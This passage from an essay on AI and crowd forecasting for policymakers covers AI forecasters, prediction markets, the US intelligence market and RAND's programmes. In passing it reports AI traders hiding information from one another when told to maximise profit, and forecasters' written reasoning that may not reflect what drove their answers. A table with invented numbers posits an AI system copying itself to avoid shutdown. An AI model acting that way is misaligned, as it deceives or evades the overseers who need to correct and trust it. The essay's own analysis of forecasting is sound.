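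Polished reasoning can also mislead. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) describes tests in which models forecast events whose outcomes they might already know, while pretending not to. Models trained to reason at length wrote the cleanest explanations, but their forecasts differed most from those made without knowing the outcomes.

Sarfati and colleagues also trained a small program to estimate from the model's internal activity whether its answer was right. When they changed the evidence, that estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84% of cases, and in 78.5% of those where removing an article had left the written reasoning unchanged. This check requires access to the inside of the model, which a government that buys forecasts from a company may not have, but the government could still ask the company to rerun a forecast without a particular source. These tests used models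 much smaller than those behind the leading bots, whose written reasoning may be either more or less faithful.

### Offering a language model money

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether the prospect of winning bets makes language models more accurate. Three models predicted whether six others would answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In half the runs, they answered only yes or no. In the other half, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 imaginary coins on each prediction and were told to finish with as many coins as possible.

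Accuracy was 79.1% without bets and 81.5% with them. Each condition had only nine runs, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The models that bet did worse in the first of four rounds and better afterwards, perhaps because seeing their balance helped them learn from mistakes.

The size of the bets was more informative than the overall accuracy. Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right 168 times out of 170, while those of 1,000 or less were right 74% of the time. But the models that did not bet had no way to express confidence, and asking them for a probability might have been just as informative. The study also provides little evidence about explanations, because they were limited to about 20 words. In Galanis's markets, AI traders told to maximise profit hid information from one another, so a sponsor who gives an AI forecaster an incentive to win may bring back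 the secrecy she hoped to avoid.

### Asking AI systems about AI

Forecasting success on elections and interest rates may not carry over to AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI has since solved two. Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts he consulted do not think AI is a special case.

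One possible cause is Metaculus's standard prompt, which tells its bots that good forecasters favour the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice about most elections and treaties, but the sceptics and the concerned experts argued for eight weeks without settling whether it applies to AI. A bot with this prompt starts from the sceptics' assumption, and its rationale may present that assumption as a conclusion.

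Long-range questions are harder still, because nobody has been able to test the systems on them. Alexander asked two systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies are putting money and effort into such a treaty, decided that the question lay outside what AI forecasters are good at. He admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time their forecasts conflicted with his views. He may be right about their limits, but a minister should decide which kinds of question she trusts an AI to answer before she sees the answers.

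A technology company's model might also be biased, Alexander suggests, or a government might force bias on it. On AI risk the conflict of interest is direct, because a high forecast could lead to rules that cost the model's maker money. Comparing several systems may not reveal bias if they run on the same model. In Metaculus's spring survey, the ten best-placed independent bot makers who replied all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, at least as part of their system. Agreement among their bots would be weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who had researched the question separately. A market in which AI systems bet against each other could expose a biased one on questions that resolve soon, but not on whether a catastrophe will happen before 2050.

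Ministers also need to know how a policy would change the risk, such as whether compulsory safety tests would make a disaster less likely. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such "if" questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. Even a correct answer can mislead, because governments may require tests only once AI has become more dangerous, so disasters could be more common in countries with tests than in those without. The institute is studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

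## What policymakers do with a price and with an argument

A forecast helps a government only if someone reads it and acts differently as a result. Forecasters often say their work "informs" policy, which is a weaker claim and harder to check. The US intelligence agencies spent ten years finding out whether analysts would use a crowd's forecasts if these were available on their own computers.

### A market inside the intelligence agencies

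In 2010 IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network. Traders bet points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market with traditional written analysis. They took 41 reports, each reflecting the consensus of leading analysts from several agencies, and turned statements in them into 99 questions for the market. Because the reports gave their forecasts in words, such as "moderate confidence" that violence would spread, five other experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each forecast implied. On average, the market's forecasts differed from the outcome by 30 percentage points and the reports' by 42.

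The market's newer information explains little of this gap. The questions were posted on the market at least 13 days after each report was published, and sometimes months later, but the market's lead was largest on the questions posted soonest. When the readers allowed for events since publication, the reports' average error fell only to 39 points.

The readers also disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, their estimates of the implied probability differed by at least 50 percentage points. After reading the same page, one minister could conclude that violence was unlikely while another began planning for it.

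The market was not very good either. Only 4 of the 15 events to which it gave roughly a 70% chance happened. Stastny and Lehner's figures imply that about 18 of the 99 events happened, so answering 30% to every question would have earned a Brier score of about 0.16, on a scale of 0 to 1 where lower is better. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is* (Mandel, 2019) gives scores of 0.188 for the market and 0.252 for the reports. The study used prices from early in each question's life, when traders knew least, which may have hurt the market's score.

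Mandel's main point is that the five readers' own forecasts, made before they opened the reports, scored 0.194, almost the same as the market. They also correlated at 0.52 with the readers' estimates of what the reports implied. Mandel suspects that readers partly read their own opinions into the text. If so, the study compared the market with five individuals and provides little evidence about the reports.

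Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, answer that two forecasts of the same events will always be correlated. If you predict next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copy out a website's predictions, both lists will show July as warmer than January, even though your own predictions didn't affect your copying. To allow for this, they compared each reader's opinions with the reader's own interpretations of the reports and with other readers' interpretations. The average correlations were 0.43 and 0.26. From the difference, they estimate that readers' opinions explain about 12% of the variation in their interpretations. They also argue that it is fair to judge a report by what its readers take from it. That seems right for a minister, whose opinions will also affect how she reads it. But Mandel's figures still count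 against the idea that the market succeeded because of the crowd, since five analysts working alone did about as well.

Stastny and Lehner conclude that readers could learn from a report's analysis of causes even when its forecast was wrong. In 37 cases a reader moved her forecast away from the report's view. One reader started at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and went down to 25%. Of these 37 changes, 32 improved the forecast, compared with 72 of the 153 changes towards the report's view. This evidence is weaker than it looks. About four-fifths of the events did not happen, so lowering a forecast for any reason would usually have improved it. If most of the 37 changes were downward, 32 improvements is close to what chance would produce.

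### Why analysts rarely cited it

The market's funding ran out in 2020. One official estimated that analysts had cited it in 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime, or at most once for every 9,500 forecasts. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022) to find out why so few reports cited it. None of them knew of any attempt to put the Good Judgment Project's forecasts into finished reports.

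| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

"Bureaucratic politics" covers several problems. No office had the job of getting the forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council took it on and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders considered it outside a research agency's mission. The market gave a junior analyst's bet the same weight as a senior analyst's. Some interviewees thought managers feared a permanent record of their mistakes. One analyst had assumed the traders were bored people "who did not have an actual job". Many interviewees said a single powerful supporter, such as an undersecretary who asked to see the crowd's forecast in every report, would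 have solved much of this.

The lack of interest may have been reasonable. One interviewee said that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Suppose a minister could spend $200 million on safety tests for power-grid software, and the tests would halve the $10 billion in damage from an AI-driven attack. The tests would be worth buying at any chance of attack above 4%, including both 20% and 40%. But if they would prevent only 1% of the damage, they would not be worth buying even if an attack were certain. An argument about whether the tests work would therefore help her far more than a more accurate market price.

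The 8% for lack of transparency may understate how much officials mind a number without reasons, because the figures come mainly from answers to a question about how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, which invites people to talk about budgets and offices. When Samotin and colleagues asked what should accompany a forecast in a report, most answers concerned the method, and others the forecasters' expertise, their past record or the evidence. One interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it. The market let traders exchange rationales, but nobody systematically turned them into something an official could read.

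Sixty percent of the interviewees would require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. A price could then lead to an argument, because an analyst who thinks an attack has a 60% chance when the market price implies 20% would have to write down what she knows that the traders don't, or what she thinks they have misjudged. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the rule as a formality. Most of the interviewees had links to forecasting projects, so the rule may be less popular among other analysts.

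### Questions that suit a contest

Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, thinks forecasters find these explanations too flattering. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, he writes that leaders keen on the idea often ask him for help, and that he nearly always advises against it.

His main reason is that a contest needs questions that players consider fair, which means narrow events with strict rules. A good contest question is whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles before a given date, but the leader wants to know how worried to be about North Korea, or what to do about it. A contest on AI risk has the same difficulty. Organisers can easily score forecasts of whether an AI-driven attack will cut power to 100,000 homes before July, but a minister has to decide which companies to regulate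 and how.

Story also points out that someone has to think of a question before anyone can forecast it, so a system that only answers questions cannot warn of a danger nobody has noticed. He puts the cost of running an internal contest at six figures or more, much of it for writing questions.

He does think contests can discipline a debate in which many people have reasons to lie or are too emotional to think clearly, and that they can identify skilled forecasters. He compares contests to wrestling at the ancient Olympics, which was a good way to find strong fighters but a poor model for fighting a war. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he says, superforecasters gave useful early advice about vaccines and masks, but mostly on Twitter, in group chats and in private briefing documents rather than on the forecasting sites.

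Story therefore recommends briefings by well-calibrated forecasters. At the Swift Centre, where he works, a panel breaks a large topic, such as whether Russia will use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, into smaller questions, including what would follow if it did. The forecasters give probabilities and written comments. This fits what the officials asked for, but the evidence for it is thin. Story chose his pandemic examples after the fact and from among his friends, and nobody has counted the advice that turned out badly. He admits that he is promoting his own organisation's work.

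### Where a bare price is enough

Central bankers can do more with an unexplained price than most officials can. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) examines Kalshi's markets on interest rates, inflation and unemployment. The outcome that traders thought most likely on the day before each Fed meeting was always correct, a better record than that of the futures contracts investors usually consult. About 150 days ahead, Kalshi was roughly as accurate as the professional forecasters surveyed by the New York Fed. Its forecasts of the main measure of inflation were more accurate than Bloomberg's consensus of economists, and its unemployment forecasts were equally accurate.

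Kalshi's prices also show how uncertain traders are. In July 2025, a contract that paid $1 if the Fed's rate was above 4% after its December meeting cost 40 cents, and one for a rate above 4.25% cost 22 cents. The difference implies an 18% chance of a rate above 4% but no higher than 4.25%. The New York Fed's survey comes out about every six weeks, whereas these prices can change within minutes. The implied chance of a rate cut that July rose to 25% after two Fed governors spoke, then fell after a strong employment report.

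A central banker didn't need anyone to explain that fall in the price. She could see which news came just before it, and she has a well-tested model in which strong employment makes a rate cut less likely. The Fed meets eight times a year, so after three years she also has 24 results to judge the traders by.

The Fed has another use for these prices that a minister worried about AI does not. Investors' beliefs about interest rates affect how much people borrow and spend, so the Fed needs to know those beliefs even when they are wrong. If traders expect a cut that the Fed does not intend to make, officials learn that they have communicated badly. A minister would learn little about an AI catastrophe from finding out that traders were wrong about it.

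AI risk offers none of the other advantages either. A question about 2050 produces one result in 24 years, and its price can drift because traders' money is tied up for so long. If the price doubled from 10% to 20%, officials would have no accepted model to explain why. One official might blame a new AI system and want to restrict it, while another might blame a failed treaty and want to reopen talks. The price of a catastrophe contract can also be out of date, because contracts on extreme outcomes trade so little, even in Kalshi's interest-rate markets.

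A price might still work as an alarm. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests an intelligence service could assign more analysts to a subject when the market's probability rises, but thinks this helps in practice only if the trend is clear. The analysts would then have to find the reasons themselves.

The Fed's adoption of these markets is also easy to overstate. Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) called the study a "credibility win" for Kalshi, but it is a working paper that presents its three authors' views, not the Federal Reserve's. Diercks and colleagues argue that the prices would be valuable to policymakers, which doesn't show that a price changed a decision.

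### Programmes that ask for reasons

The largest recent American attempt to give policymakers both numbers and reasons began in 2020 as Foretell, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its successor, INFER, started at the University of Maryland in 2022 with seed funding from Open Philanthropy and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024 (RAND describes the history in a programme update). RAND's researchers and the policymakers they support supplied the questions, and the site asked forecasters for a rationale as well as a probability, according to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

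An archive that RAND keeps online records 200,901 forecasts and 183,752 written rationales, or about nine rationales for every ten forecasts. Top Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, seldom commented when they didn't have to. RAND's programme also had leaderboards, so rivalry evidently doesn't stop people from writing something when the organisers ask for it, though the count doesn't show how much they held back. The programme averaged about 450 rationales for each of its 409 questions, far more than any official would read, so their usefulness depended on someone summarising them.

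RAND (2024) reviewed the first year of its forecasting work and described several projects that used the forecasts. The project closest to AI policy was about whether China could build advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on computer chips. Ying Yi Dang, a fellow at RAND, said that her team was comparing the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's analysts and that the results would "help inform proposed policy actions". Another team planned to use forecasts in published commentaries on Africa, and a US government client collected forecasts on possible crises around the world. The review does not name a decision that changed because of the forecasts.

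RAND has since ended the programme. Its closing notice gives no reason, so the closure is not evidence that officials found the forecasts useless. RAND researchers still recommend the method. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) urge intelligence analysts to use forecasting alongside their existing methods.

Britain's intelligence community has its own crowd-forecasting programme, Cosmic Bazaar. Samotin and colleagues suggest studying it to learn how a programme's design affects whether officials use it. There is little public evidence of what British ministers have done with its forecasts.

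The evidence on AI risk is just as limited. In 2025 and 2026, no government or AI company seems to have publicly reported changing a decision because of a forecast of AI risk. Forecasts may have had some influence that went unreported, because advice to ministers is often secret and an official may remember a number without recalling where she read it. A government could test for this influence by asking officials to write down, before they see a forecast, what they would do at different probabilities. If a minister wrote that she would require safety tests above 4% and then received a forecast of 9%, anyone could check whether the forecast had changed her plans.

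### Choosing short questions for a long one

Foretell's organisers already knew that crowds do well on specific events in the near future and badly on the broad questions that policymakers ask. According to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020), they wrote three scenarios for the AI industry and US-China relations, and broke them into short-run questions. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint paper from RAND and Metaculus, develops this into a routine. Experts write scenarios, identify what drives each one, and list early signs that it is happening. They turn these signs into resolvable questions and keep those whose answers would be most informative. As forecasts change, the organisers use the probabilities and rationales to update the scenarios, and brief policymakers in time for their planning.

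A conditional tree makes the choice of questions more exact. The forecaster starts with a long-run estimate and asks how much each short-run event would change it. In an example with invented numbers, she gives AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050 and considers three events that could happen by the end of 2028.

| Event by the end of 2028 | Chance of the event | Risk by 2050 if it happens | Risk by 2050 if it doesn't | Value of the question |
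|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that a leading AI system has copied itself to avoid shutdown | 20% | 13% | 3% | 16 |
| An AI-driven attack kills at least 1,000 people | 1% | 25% | 4.8% | 4 |
| An AI system passes a difficult new programming test | 90% | 5.2% | 3.2% | 0.4 |

The value is the average squared change in her long-run estimate, in percentage points. For the first event it is

0.2 × (13 − 5)² + 0.8 × (3 − 5)² = 12.8 + 3.2 = 16.

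Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.0016, the amount she expects the answer to improve her Brier score on the 2050 question, on a scale of 0 to 1. The deadly attack would alarm her most, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is worth only a quarter as much. The programming test would make a good contest question, but it is almost worthless here because she already expects the system to pass and would hardly change her mind if it didn't.

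She can then add more branches. If testers find that an AI system has copied itself, she might estimate a 50% chance that governments make safety tests compulsory within a year, and put the risk of catastrophe at 8% if they do and 18% if they don't. These average to the 13% in the table. A minister can now see from the tree which path is most dangerous and when the government would have to act to leave it. The ten-point gap doesn't prove that compulsory tests would cut the risk by that much.

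LEAP's separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress already amount to a tree with one fork. Officials would learn more from additional forks, but each requires another probability from busy panellists.

With this method, anyone can score part of the forecast, the 20%, by the start of 2029. The 13% and the 3% have to wait until 2050, and only one of them can ever be scored, because each assumes a different answer to the short question. These two figures connect the short question to the long one, so the forecaster has to explain in writing why a self-copying AI system would make a catastrophe about four times as likely.

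### Testing what changes an official's mind

No published experiment seems to have compared how officials' forecasts and decisions change when some are given a probability, others an argument and a third group both. Samotin and colleagues cite experiments in which small differences in probabilities influenced national security professionals' decisions, but those experiments tested only numbers. Stastny and Lehner's five readers saw written reports without a market price. The Good Judgment Project compared shared numbers with team discussion, but its volunteers were trying to be accurate and did not have to make policy.

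Analysts told Lehner and Stastny that readers tend to assume a numerical probability comes from a formal statistical analysis, so officials may give a bare number too much weight. A vivid argument can also influence them more than it should.

An experiment would have to measure what officials decide as well as what they believe. A minister might read that an AI disaster would most likely start with unpatched software in the power grid. She might leave her estimate of the probability of a disaster at 5% but still move money from drone defences to fixing the grid's software. If the researchers recorded only her estimate, they would conclude that the argument had no effect.
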